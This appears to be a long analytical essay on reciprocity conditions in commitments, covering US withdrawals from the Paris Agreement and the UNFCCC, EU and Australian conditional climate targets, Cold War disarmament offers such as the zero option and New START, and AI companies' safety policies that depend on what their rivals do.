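Trump also said he might stay in on better terms, which his administration variously called "fair", "suitable" or "more favorable". Two years later, Biniaz could find no sign that anyone had explained what these terms were. One possibility she suggested was to ask other large economies for stronger targets during the year between giving notice and leaving, and to complete the withdrawal only if they refused. A president whose main worry was China would have had good reason to try this. Byrd had named six countries and the years their limits should cover, but Trump never told other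 governments what his condition was, so they had no way to meet it.

Twenty-two senators wrote to Trump in favour of withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, focusing on the risk that environmental groups might use the agreement in American courts. Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, similarly worried that it might hinder the repeal of Obama's power-plant rules. Biniaz considers the legal argument baseless, but even if it were sound, a stricter Chinese target would not have addressed it.

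The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in November 2020. President Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office in January 2021, and the country became a party again 30 days later.

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He justified it in his executive order by saying that recent environmental agreements did not reflect American values or achievements and sent taxpayers' money to countries that did not need or deserve it. He told supporters the same day that the United States would not sabotage its own industries while China polluted freely. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, under the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025). ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* notes that no other country has left.

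By then Trump had also ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). He gave the order on 7 January 2026, after a review, begun in early 2025, of whether each of the country's international commitments still served the national interest. The second notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), states that the withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027.

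Biniaz suspects two other reasons. Some officials in Trump's first term had defended staying in a climate agreement, but nobody took their place in his second. And some people in Washington were annoyed at how easily Biden had rejoined Paris. Only parties to the convention can join Paris, so leaving the convention might make a return harder. She thinks a future president could still rely on the Senate's 1992 consent to rejoin the convention, although no court has ruled on this.

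Reciprocity explains this last withdrawal least of all. The convention set no binding emissions targets, even the Global Climate Coalition had supported it, and the 1997 resolution did not call for leaving it. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that Trump has called global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". Someone who believes that has little reason to accept limits on American emissions, whatever China does.

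### Whose demands changed

Some of those who had worried about China were satisfied, or at least became easier to satisfy. Kerry and Hagel both supported Paris. Several companies bought a newspaper advertisement in 2017 urging Trump to stay in, and Milkoreit notes that a growing number of fossil-fuel companies had come to support a global agreement, at least verbally, because it would treat competitors alike. One would expect this of a manufacturer that had mainly feared losing orders to China. But it was also easy to voice support for an agreement with no binding targets, and companies said almost nothing in public when Trump left the convention.

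Other opponents, who had once complained that China was outside the system, now complained that its target was too late and too weak. People often raise their demands to avoid a deal, but part of this demand was not new, since the 1997 text had already required mandatory commitments. How these critics treated American limits that had little to do with foreign competition can help show whether they were sincere.

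Votes in Congress in late 2015 were a fairly good test of the demand for reciprocity. About a year after China's announcement, and around the time of the Paris conference, both chambers passed resolutions to overturn the administration's limits on power-plant emissions. Obama blocked the resolutions. Leakage was a poor reason to object to limits on power plants. A senator could still have preferred to hold back American cuts as a bargaining chip, but China had just made an offer, and Congress voted to scrap the limits without requesting a better one.

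Many of the loudest opponents had never really demanded reciprocity. Inhofe, who had promised in 1997 to oppose ratification whatever happened, told other governments in 2015 to take note that Congress did not support Obama's climate agenda. When Hagel and Kerry testified in 2019, conservative members of the House committee called fears about the climate "alarmist notions", according to Roll Call's *Kerry, Hagel rip Trump’s climate policies, and battle Republicans on House panel* (2019). Trump was not in the Senate in 1997, and neither were most of the people who supported his withdrawals. Their conduct is not evidence of whether Byrd, or the unions that shared his concern, had been sincere.

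No one ever offered what the senators had asked for. China never proposed a binding limit on its emissions between 1997 and 2015, and by the end American negotiators were not asking for one. A senator from 1997 could therefore have opposed the Paris Agreement without being inconsistent. There is stronger evidence that those who cited China after 2015 were using reciprocity to avoid commitment, because most of their other objections, to the cost, the science or American regulations, would have remained even if China had offered much more.

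The withdrawals also made such an offer less likely. Biniaz warned in 2019 that governments had redesigned the international climate system largely to American specifications and might hesitate to do so again. In November 2026, a delegation of 18 House members went to the UN climate conference in Turkey, where the administration had sent nobody. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that one of them, Yassamin Ansari, acknowledged the damage to trust and predicted that the United States would not lead again until a Democratic president took office in 2029. A Chinese official weighing a tighter target in exchange for an American promise would have to consider that the United States had left the Paris Agreement twice in less than six years.

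## European and Australian climate targets that would rise if others acted

The European Union and Australia also made part of their climate effort depend on other countries, but each first promised a smaller emissions cut that it would make whatever others did. These unconditional targets for 2020 were 20% for the EU and 5% for Australia. Neither raised its 2020 target, but the unconditional targets remained in place.

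### The European offer

At a summit in Brussels on 8–9 March 2007, European leaders made a "firm independent commitment" to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20% below their 1990 level by 2020 (Council of the European Union, *Presidency Conclusions*, 2007). They would raise the cut to 30% as part of a global agreement for the years after 2012 if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries to "contributing adequately according to their responsibilities and respective capabilities".

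Europe's minimum target was also meant to persuade other countries. In Agence Europe's *Spring Summit may choose to make targets on renewables binding*, Stavros Dimas, the EU's environment commissioner, said Europe would set an example to convince the United States and others.

The leaders didn't define "comparable" or "adequately", but they did say that developed countries should together cut emissions by about 30%. The EU added in a later submission, included in the UNFCCC's *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets to be implemented by Parties* (2011), that developing countries as a group should keep their emissions 15–30% below the growth then predicted. Because these figures covered large groups, an American or Chinese official could not work out from them what their own country had to do. By April 2011 the EU was using an even vaguer standard, telling a UN workshop that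 everyone had to contribute their "fair share", as Third World Network reported.

No outside body would judge whether other countries had done enough. European governments kept that decision for themselves.

### Why the EU stayed at 20%

On 26 May 2010, five months after the Copenhagen conference, the European Commission said in its *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) that the conditions for raising the EU's target were "clearly not met". This was hard to dispute. A later estimate put the combined pledges of the Annex I countries at 12–18% below 1990 levels, and the American target, converted from its 2005 base year, was only a few per cent below 1990 levels.

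But the recession had reduced European emissions to about 14% below 1990 levels by 2009, more than two-thirds of the way to the EU's 20% target for 2020. In 2008 the Commission had expected that target to cost at least €70 billion in the year 2020. It now expected the target to cost €48 billion and a 30% cut to cost €81 billion, which was €11 billion more than governments had once been prepared to pay for the 20% cut.

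The Commission also worried that the 20% target had become so easy to meet that it would do little good. In the EU's emissions trading system, the price of an allowance to emit one tonne had fallen from about €25 to €8 in early 2009. Cheap allowances gave companies less reason to invest in cleaner technology, but the Commission acknowledged that the recession had also left them with less money to invest.

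Europeans were now arguing mostly about whether a bigger cut would be good for Europe. In October 2010 environment ministers agreed to keep studying the options. The following March Connie Hedegaard, the climate commissioner, argued that a 25% cut was feasible if the EU met its energy-saving goal. The EU would then have exceeded its unconditional target without waiting for other countries to act.

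On 21 June 2011, EU ministers nearly endorsed a text that described a 25% cut as consistent with the EU's plans for 2050. Most were preparing to leave when the Polish minister announced that Prime Minister Donald Tusk opposed it. The other 26 governments supported the text, according to Agence Europe's *Poland puts brakes on roadmap 2050* (2011), though the French minister said Italy had also resisted an earlier draft.

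In March 2012 Denmark, which was chairing the talks, dropped the 25% figure to win Poland over, as the campaign group Friends of the Earth Europe complained. Poland still vetoed the remaining proposals, which included cuts of 40% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. DW's *Poland vetoes EU CO2 targets* (2012) reported that the Polish government thought it too early to set targets for after 2020, especially for Europe alone.

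This was a reciprocity argument, and it may have been sincere. But Poland generated most of its electricity from coal, so a tighter target would have been expensive for it even if the United States and China had matched every cut. One reluctant government could also hold up the other 26. Other countries therefore had to meet the EU's condition and also depend on Poland to agree that they had met it.

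### Australia's 5, 15 and 25%

Australia's government first offered to cut emissions to 5% below 2000 levels unconditionally, and by up to 15% if others acted. In May 2009 it added a 25% option. These targets were equivalent to 4%, 14% and 24% below 1990 levels. When Penny Wong, the climate minister, submitted the range to the UN in January 2010, she described the policy as doing "no more and no less than the rest of the world", according to AFP's *Australia to put forward unchanged carbon cuts to UN* (2010).

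The Climate Change Authority, an independent body that advised the government on its targets, tested each condition in February 2014. The full wording is in its *Global action and Australia's role* (2014).

| Cut by 2020 | What others had to do | Authority's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | No condition to test |
| More than 5% | Make their targets clear and credible, with clear rules for counting emissions and trading credits | Met |
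| 15% | Reach an agreement in which major developing economies "restrain emissions substantially" and advanced economies make commitments "comparable to Australia's" | Unclear, partly met |
| 25% | Take action capable of holding greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million or lower | Not met |

The Australian government had set much more specific conditions than the EU. Its 15% cut required advanced economies to jointly reduce their emissions by 15–25% below 1990 levels, and the world to be on track to hold greenhouse gases at 510–540 parts per million.

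The Authority found that the estimated cut of 12–18% only partly overlapped with the required range, and that most studies expected concentrations of about 550 parts per million, just above the limit. The estimates were uncertain enough that it could not rule out success, and it accepted that reasonable people might disagree.

The economist Frank Jotzo argued in *Yes we can …* in 2010 that the Copenhagen pledges already satisfied the 15% condition, because most major countries, rich and poor, were planning to cut their emissions per unit of national income by 35–50% between 2005 and 2020. But a few years later the Business Council of Australia saw no evidence in the pledges that any condition had been met, even the one for going just beyond 5%.

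Much of the trouble came from the word "comparable", because a government could pick whichever comparison suited it. The American target was 17% below 2005 levels, or 20% below 2000 levels. To match the cut from 2000, Australia had to reduce its emissions by 20%, but to match the cut from 2005 it had to go only 10% below its 2000 level, because its emissions had risen between those years. Australia's targets also looked weak when the Authority compared emissions per person, and stronger when it compared each target with what the country would otherwise have emitted.

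### Australia's response to a condition that was met

The Authority recommended a 15% cut plus "carryover", the credit Australia had earned by emitting less than its generous Kyoto limit for 2008–2012. By the Authority's figures in *Global action to reduce greenhouse gas emissions*, this would have limited Australia to 4,193 million tonnes over 2013–2020, instead of the 4,619 million allowed under the 5% target.

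Several industry groups objected that developing countries had not promised substantial restraint and that rich countries had not made comparable commitments. The Authority disputed both claims and added that such commitments were conditions for the 15% target. The government had not required either for a smaller step beyond 5%.

By then Australia had a new government under Tony Abbott, who became prime minister in September 2013. SBS reported that in November he said Australia had made no commitment to go beyond 5%, and that there was "no evidence" of similar action elsewhere. His environment minister, Greg Hunt, said other countries' commitments had to be binding and that Australia would not review its target until 2015. The Conversation's *Is Australia shirking its international climate commitments?* pointed out that both requirements were new. The Authority also said the original conditions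 did not require a legally binding agreement.

Australia had committed to telling other countries by 30 April 2014 whether it would raise its target, according to the Climate Change Authority's *Targets and Progress Review Final Report*. In March, two senators from the governing coalition recommended in the Parliament of Australia's *Dissenting Report from Government Senators* waiting until 2015 and then looking at "comparable real global action". The target stayed at 5%. Hunt's bill to repeal the carbon tax would also have abolished the Authority, according to Eco-Business' *Hunt sticks with emissions target*.

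The coalition added requirements after an independent body had found the old ones met, as one would expect of an actor that didn't want the deal. It had supported the 5–25% range before the election, so it could not simply attribute the conditions to its opponents. But the previous Labor government, which wrote the conditions, had not gone beyond 5% either.

Strictly speaking, Abbott did not break a promise by staying at 5%. Labor had said it would not go further until certain conditions were met, which did not commit it to going further once they were. The 15% offer was firmer, but it was for a cut of "up to" 15%, which a government could satisfy with 6%.

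### Did the offers move anyone?

There is little sign that the European or Australian offer changed another country's 2020 pledge, and no major emitter is known to have raised its pledge to trigger either one. The United States based its target on a bill in Congress, and Canada promised to copy whatever the Americans enacted.

The EU did influence some of its neighbours. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland offered to cut emissions by 30% on almost the same terms as the EU. But these offers were also conditional, and the EU needed firm commitments from other countries.

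The extra cuts were also too small to give other countries much reason to act. The EU produced about 11% of the world's emissions in 2009, so raising its target from 20% to 30% would have cut roughly 1.3% of the global total. Raising Australia's target from 5% to 25% would have cut about 0.25%. China, which produced 22% of the world's emissions, was unlikely to redesign its energy policy in return for cuts of that size.

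Conditional offers could also lead to deadlock. New Zealand and Australia were waiting for comparable efforts from other developed countries, including the EU, while the EU was waiting for the same from them. If each government counted only what the others had firmly promised, all could keep their lower targets and correctly report that their conditions had not been met. The largest gap, though, was between what the EU wanted and what the United States was offering, and small countries could not have closed it.

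Dimas's hope that Europe would lead by example is harder to test. Aklin and his colleagues found that only unconditional pledges win support abroad. If so, the unconditional 20% target was the more persuasive part of Europe's offer. But they measured public opinion, and no government is known to have raised its own target because of Europe's 20% pledge.

### What the floor was worth

The floors mattered most once the conditions had failed.

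| | EU | Australia | United States after 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut promised whatever others did | 20% below 1990 | 5% below 2000 | None |
| Larger cut if others acted | 30% | Up to 15%, or 25% | Clinton's Kyoto target, if the Senate approved |
| Target that applied in the end | 20% | 5% | None under Kyoto |

The EU had written its 20% target into law, with a cap on emissions from power stations and heavy industry and national limits for most other sources. Those laws still applied when other countries did less than the EU had hoped. The United States had no binding national limit in place when developing countries refused the Senate's terms. The unconditional part of Clinton's offer did not include an emissions target.

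Australia's unconditional 5% emissions target survived a change of government. Abbott set out to repeal the carbon tax, Labor's main policy for reducing emissions, but he kept the target, which his senators called a bipartisan commitment. By contrast, Bush's rejection of Kyoto in 2001 left the United States with no international target.

The EU and Australia both met their unconditional targets. European emissions were about a quarter below their 1990 level in 2019 and about 30% below it in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy. The Commission had calculated in 2010 that a 30% target would require a domestic cut of 25%, with foreign credits and saved-up allowances covering the rest. The EU therefore made roughly the domestic cut it had said it would make only if others acted. Australia kept its emissions for 2013–2020 within the budget that its 5% target implied.

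Part of the explanation is that the unconditional targets were low. By 2009 the recession had already caused much of the emissions cut the EU needed, and Australia started with credit from a lenient Kyoto limit. Emissions also fell in the United States, which had no Kyoto target, so the totals alone don't show how much of the European or Australian reduction resulted from having an unconditional target.

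## Arms control demands that the other side was expected to refuse

Long before governments negotiated about the climate, American and Soviet diplomats made each other disarmament offers that they expected the other side to refuse. One of these, the "zero option" of 1981, became a treaty six years later. A more recent American demand, that China accept limits on its nuclear weapons alongside the United States and Russia, has made no progress since 2019.

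### The joker

In *The diplomacy of disarmament*, the political scientist Joseph Nogee (1960) reviewed the first fourteen years of disarmament talks after the Second World War. He found that every plan from either side combined popular proposals with at least one that "the other side could not possibly accept", which he called the "joker". The proposer could then tell the world that its rival opposed disarmament altogether. Spanier and Nogee (1962) published a book-length study of this Soviet–American "gamesmanship", *The politics of disarmament*.

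The talks on troop numbers included several demands that the other side was expected to refuse. The Soviet Union had a much larger army, and from 1948 it proposed that all the major powers cut their forces by a third, which would have preserved its lead. Western governments wanted fixed ceilings. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted nearly the same ceilings they had suggested: 1 to 1.5 million troops for the largest powers and 650,000 each for Britain and France. But it also required countries to close their military bases abroad, which in Nogee's view meant dissolving NATO. When Soviet negotiators offered the same ceilings in 1956, the Americans rejected them and asked for 2.5 million. The Soviet side later accepted that figure too, but with new conditions. The two sides seemed to be converging on the numbers, but each time one of these demands had served its purpose, it was replaced with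 another.

Nogee did not think every joker was a trick, since some may have been bargaining points and others may have reflected unsettled disputes within a government. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union was well known to guard its veto. Nogee thought the Americans might have dropped the demand if Moscow had accepted everything else, but they never offered to. He doubted that Congress would have approved the plan anyway.

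He found the pattern clearest in Soviet proposals, though the two sides used it more equally in the talks on nuclear tests. In June 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to international control posts on its territory, which removed the main Western objection to a test ban. The United States then added the condition that both sides stop producing nuclear material for weapons. It formally dropped this condition in early 1959, and a partial test ban followed in 1963.

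Morton Halperin worked on arms control at the Pentagon in the 1960s. In *Arms Control*, Halperin (1983) recalled that the early American proposals always had a joker, usually a demand for inspections so intrusive that Soviet leaders were sure to refuse. As a young consultant, he had to assess a compromise of 2.3 million troops, halfway between an American figure of 2.5 million and a Soviet one of 2.1 million. He asked for the study behind the American figure and learned that nobody had done one, or even worked out which forces the country would want to keep at that level. A government that expects a refusal has no need to plan for acceptance, so the missing study is better evidence of American intentions than the offer was.

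*Words of War*, a study of wartime diplomacy, explains that the American strategist Fred Iklé used the term "side-effects" for any results of talks that have nothing to do with reaching agreement, such as gaining time or shifting blame. In 1964 he defined negotiation as making explicit proposals "ostensibly for the purpose of reaching agreement", wording that allows for other purposes and is quoted in Jeong's *International Negotiation*.

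Governments sometimes seek these side effects among their own allies. In the 1970s several NATO members wanted to cut their armies, and the United States feared it would have to make up the difference, so it proposed negotiating joint reductions with the Soviet bloc instead. According to *Words of War*, both superpowers encouraged the talks while intending them to stall, and NATO countries largely kept up their military spending.

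### The zero option of 1981

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to install 572 American missiles there starting in 1983 and to negotiate with Moscow in the meantime. Hundreds of thousands of Europeans marched against the new missiles.

West Germany's Social Democrats proposed in 1979 that neither side should have intermediate-range missiles, according to *Zero-Option*, an encyclopedia entry. Their chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was under pressure from the peace movement, and his government urged the idea on Washington in 1981. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence and a determined sceptic of arms control, then took it up and made it more demanding. Time magazine reported that he extended it to SS-20s in Asia, on the grounds that the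 Soviet Union could move them west. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued for it in the White House.

In *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons* (18 November 1981), Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types. Many people in his own government thought this was hopeless. Thomas Graham, of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) that the offer was "seen as an attempt to sabotage the negotiations". Secretary of State Alexander Haig later wrote that it was absurd to expect Moscow to accept.

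They had good reason to expect a Soviet refusal. The Soviet Union had spent billions of rubles developing the SS-20 and training its crews, and Time judged the offer "simply nonnegotiable". The United States was offering to give up missiles that it had not yet deployed and that European protesters might stop without any Soviet concession. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compared the deal to trading "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds". In June 1983 Halperin saw the old habits again in Reagan's proposals, including the zero option.

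Like the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, the zero option had supporters who wanted different things. Schmidt wanted an agreement, or at least an answer to the protesters. Reagan regarded zero as the ideal outcome, according to the historian Stephan Kieninger. Some Pentagon officials saw it as a way to prolong the talks while keeping the Europeans happy. Iklé, the expert on side effects, was by then in charge of policy at the Pentagon and was Perle's immediate superior. Like the unwilling actor in the earlier numerical example, an official who did not want a deal ran little risk in proposing one that Moscow seemed certain to refuse.

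### The compromise that both governments refused

Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation in Geneva, doubted that the Soviet Union would agree to zero. In July 1982 he went for a walk in the nearby mountains with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and proposed a compromise that neither government had authorised. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, has a chapter on the talks and the walk.

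Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviet launchers would carry 225 warheads, with three on each missile, and the American launchers would carry 300, with four slow cruise missiles on each launcher. The United States would give up the Pershing II, a much faster missile that Moscow especially feared. The Soviet Union would remove most of the SS-20s facing Europe and freeze those in Asia at 90.

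Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reported that Perle vehemently opposed the deal and that Weinberger persuaded Reagan not to sacrifice the Pershing II. Moscow rejected it too, probably because Soviet leaders thought they could hold out for no American missiles at all. If Perle's only aim was to reduce the Soviet threat, the deal was a fairly good offer. But he could have believed that zero was attainable and that Nitze was giving up too early, so his opposition does not show whether he was sincere.

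### When Moscow said yes

The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed to remove all these missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. But Gorbachev would sign only if Reagan also accepted limits on his planned missile defences. He dropped this condition in February 1987, and in July he agreed to give up the last 100 warheads in Asia. He also agreed to eliminate a class of shorter-range missiles in which the Soviet Union had a large lead.

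Gorbachev's acceptance alarmed some people in the West who had been comfortable with a Soviet refusal. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon and NATO's departing military commander, Bernard Rogers, warned that Europe would be left facing larger Soviet armies with fewer nuclear weapons to deter them. The argument was serious, but it had applied equally in 1981, when NATO governments endorsed the offer.

Something similar happened with inspections, traditionally the demand that the other side was expected to refuse. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere at short notice. When the Soviet side indicated it would agree, American intelligence agencies and weapons makers worried about Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and the administration settled for narrower rules. Even these rules went much further than those in any earlier arms treaty.

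Reagan accepted the deal, and he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Senate approved it on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, with the support of Robert Byrd, then majority leader. Many officials had thought the offer behind the treaty was designed to be rejected, but by 1991 it had led the two countries to eliminate an entire class of weapons, destroying 2,692 missiles (1,846 Soviet and 846 American).

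### Firmness or Soviet politics?

Reagan's admirers credit his refusal to settle for less. Air & Space Forces Magazine, introducing a reprint of Reagan's speech, says of those who had called the offer unrealistic propaganda, "They were wrong." Kieninger similarly stresses that NATO had linked deployment to negotiation from the start and had to hold its position while Moscow made partial offers. In January 1982, for instance, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko suggested a ceiling that would have let the Soviet Union keep some of its SS-20s.

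On this account, the offer became more attractive even though its central demand had not changed. In 1981 Soviet leaders could hope that protesters would keep the American missiles out of Western Europe without any Soviet concessions. By the end of 1985 all 108 Pershing IIs were in West Germany, within minutes of targets in the western Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders could get them removed only by giving something up in return.

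Others give more credit to the change of leader in Moscow. Gorbachev's predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, had faced the same deployments and refused the zero option. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and he later condemned the original decision to deploy the SS-20. In December 1988 he also announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, whatever NATO did.

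The deployments help explain what Gorbachev gained from the treaty, but they alone do not explain why Moscow accepted in 1987 and not in 1984. A Soviet leader like Andropov might have kept refusing for years. Gorbachev might have made a deal even if NATO had accepted Nitze's compromise, though perhaps not one that removed every missile. The wording of the American offer also mattered. Because Reagan had publicly made a specific demand, Gorbachev could agree to it, and officials who had counted on a refusal could not easily withdraw the demand.

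### The demand that China join

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it. President Trump had also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. That left one treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest: the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) of 2010. It allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. It was due to expire in February 2021, but the two presidents could extend it for up to five years without a new Senate vote.

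From 2019 Trump's officials wanted a wider agreement that also covered China, and for much of 2020 they would not commit to an extension without progress towards that agreement. At talks with Russia in Vienna in June 2020, Trump's envoy, Marshall Billingslea, publicised a photograph of Chinese flags in front of empty seats, although China had not agreed to come.

China had about 320 warheads at the time, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, while the United States and Russia had roughly 6,000 each. In July, Fu Cong, who headed arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China would gladly join the talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, and added that he knew it would not. This demand was also a joker, because the United States would have had to give up about 95% of its warheads before negotiations began. Russia said it would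 not press China, and that any wider deal should include Britain and France.

The American demand was also unclear. China could have accepted New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads and still built several times as many as it had, so the ceiling would not have restrained it for years. American officials did not publicly propose a different number for China or offer it anything definite in return.

*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, argues that in American arms control more widely, opponents of any limits benefit when experts assume that only terms other countries cannot accept will win enough political support at home. The win-set is then empty, partly because of people who sincerely want an agreement.

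By the autumn of 2020 the administration had stopped insisting that China join immediately and was asking Russia for a freeze on all nuclear warheads instead. Russia offered to accept a one-year freeze together with a one-year extension of the treaty, but the two sides disagreed about verification. President Biden then dropped the extra conditions. On 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline, the two governments extended the treaty for five years.

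Dropping the demand saved the treaty's limits for a while but did not bring China into an agreement. Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023. China did not continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Russia had already suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, though it promised to respect the numerical limits.

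### After New START

New START expired in February 2026. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, recounts in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two countries worked on a replacement, but that Trump turned him down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

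The case for including China was by then much stronger than in 2020. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, and consider bilateral treaties structurally inadequate. If Russia kept 1,550 deployed warheads and China deployed all 1,500, the United States would face 3,050 while limited to 1,550 itself, and an American official could sincerely worry about that imbalance.

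But the projection was for 2035, and Putin was offering to keep the existing limits for a short period. Washington could have accepted the offer as an interim measure while continuing to press China. Limits on the United States and Russia were still worth having without China, just as American emissions cuts had been.

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, Trump again called for three-way talks. He met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three governments agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not announce any limits on weapons or steps towards them. Before the meeting, Averre (2026) had predicted in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* that Trump would not get a grand bargain, because adding China brings three sets of conflicting aims into one negotiation.

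### Why one demand succeeded

| | Zero option | Including China |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington asked for | The end of named types of Soviet missile | Limits on China, with no public figure |
| What it offered | No American missiles of the same kind | Nothing definite |
| What the other side risked by refusing | 572 new missiles in Europe | The end of a treaty it had never joined |
| Existing limits at stake | None on these missiles | New START |
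| Result | Agreement after six years | No limits by December 2026 |

Refusing the zero option hurt Moscow, because NATO went ahead and installed the missiles. China had much less to lose by refusing to join New START. It might eventually face a larger American arsenal, but the United States and Russia would immediately lose the limits on each other's arsenals. The Americans were also asking Russia to wait for a decision that only China could make.

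China may still change its answer, as Moscow did. In 1981 few people expected a Soviet leader to scrap the SS-20. China's position in 2026 has already shown some signs of shifting. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's statement before the Shenzhen meeting left out China's usual insistence that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese were willing to stop building weapons but wanted to know whether he would give up 2,000 in return.

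If Trump's account is accurate, China has now set a specific condition. Independent estimates put the American military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads and China's at around 600, so even after a cut of 2,000 the United States would have nearly three times as many as China. That demand is far easier to meet than the one Fu made in 2020. Trump said in the same interview that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but he called deep cuts "a hard thing to do for me", and the three presidents' statement later that day included no reductions.

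## AI companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did

AI companies compete much as countries do, and some of their leaders say they would slow down if their rivals did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written the most about this. In November 2026 it announced a short delay that did not depend on anyone else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind have made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

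### Rivals in the companies' safety policies

From 2023 the leading developers published policies listing the dangerous abilities they would test their models for and the safeguards each ability would require. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The 2024 edition made this depend on other companies, though only in a footnote. If a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its model would then add little to the risk. It would also admit how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to act.

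OpenAI included a similar clause in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is looser and presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

| Policy | What a rival would have to do | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Reach or approach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own requirements, while pressing for regulation |
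| OpenAI, 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Relax its safeguards, if it announces this, adds no meaningful risk and stays stricter than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not adopt similar safeguards | Decide not to adopt some of its own |

In 1997 the Senate set a condition for accepting a limit, whereas these companies set conditions for keeping one. There is a reasonable argument for such conditions when the danger is misuse, because locking down one model protects few people if anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's. The argument is weaker when the danger is that developers lose control of an AI system, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger from the first. The clauses also allow all the other companies to be less careful if one is careless. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival limits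 how far it can relax its safeguards, though a very careless rival would leave it a lot of room.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety later made this one of its main charges against the company. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Its new policy separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

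Time reported that Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. A leader can delay more easily than a company that is behind, so the first condition makes some sense. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether it was leading and how large the risk was.

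### Promises to stop if others do

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building human-level AI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of when this might apply. The promise was meant to prevent a race in the final stages of development, but OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals qualified, and companies rarely consider a competitor more trustworthy than themselves.

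Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, accepted a much broader condition in Davos in January 2026. When an interviewer asked if he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, he said he thought so. He may well have meant it, but he risked little by agreeing, because a single company anywhere could prevent the condition from being met.

In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), they asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of those models. The signers wanted governments to be able to slow every company down, but they weren't yet asking their own employers to slow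 down. Such tools would make it easier to meet any company's condition that its rivals slow down too.

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes his statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" and reports his claim that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His post drew enormous attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that chief executives added to that attention within days by calling for a slowdown.

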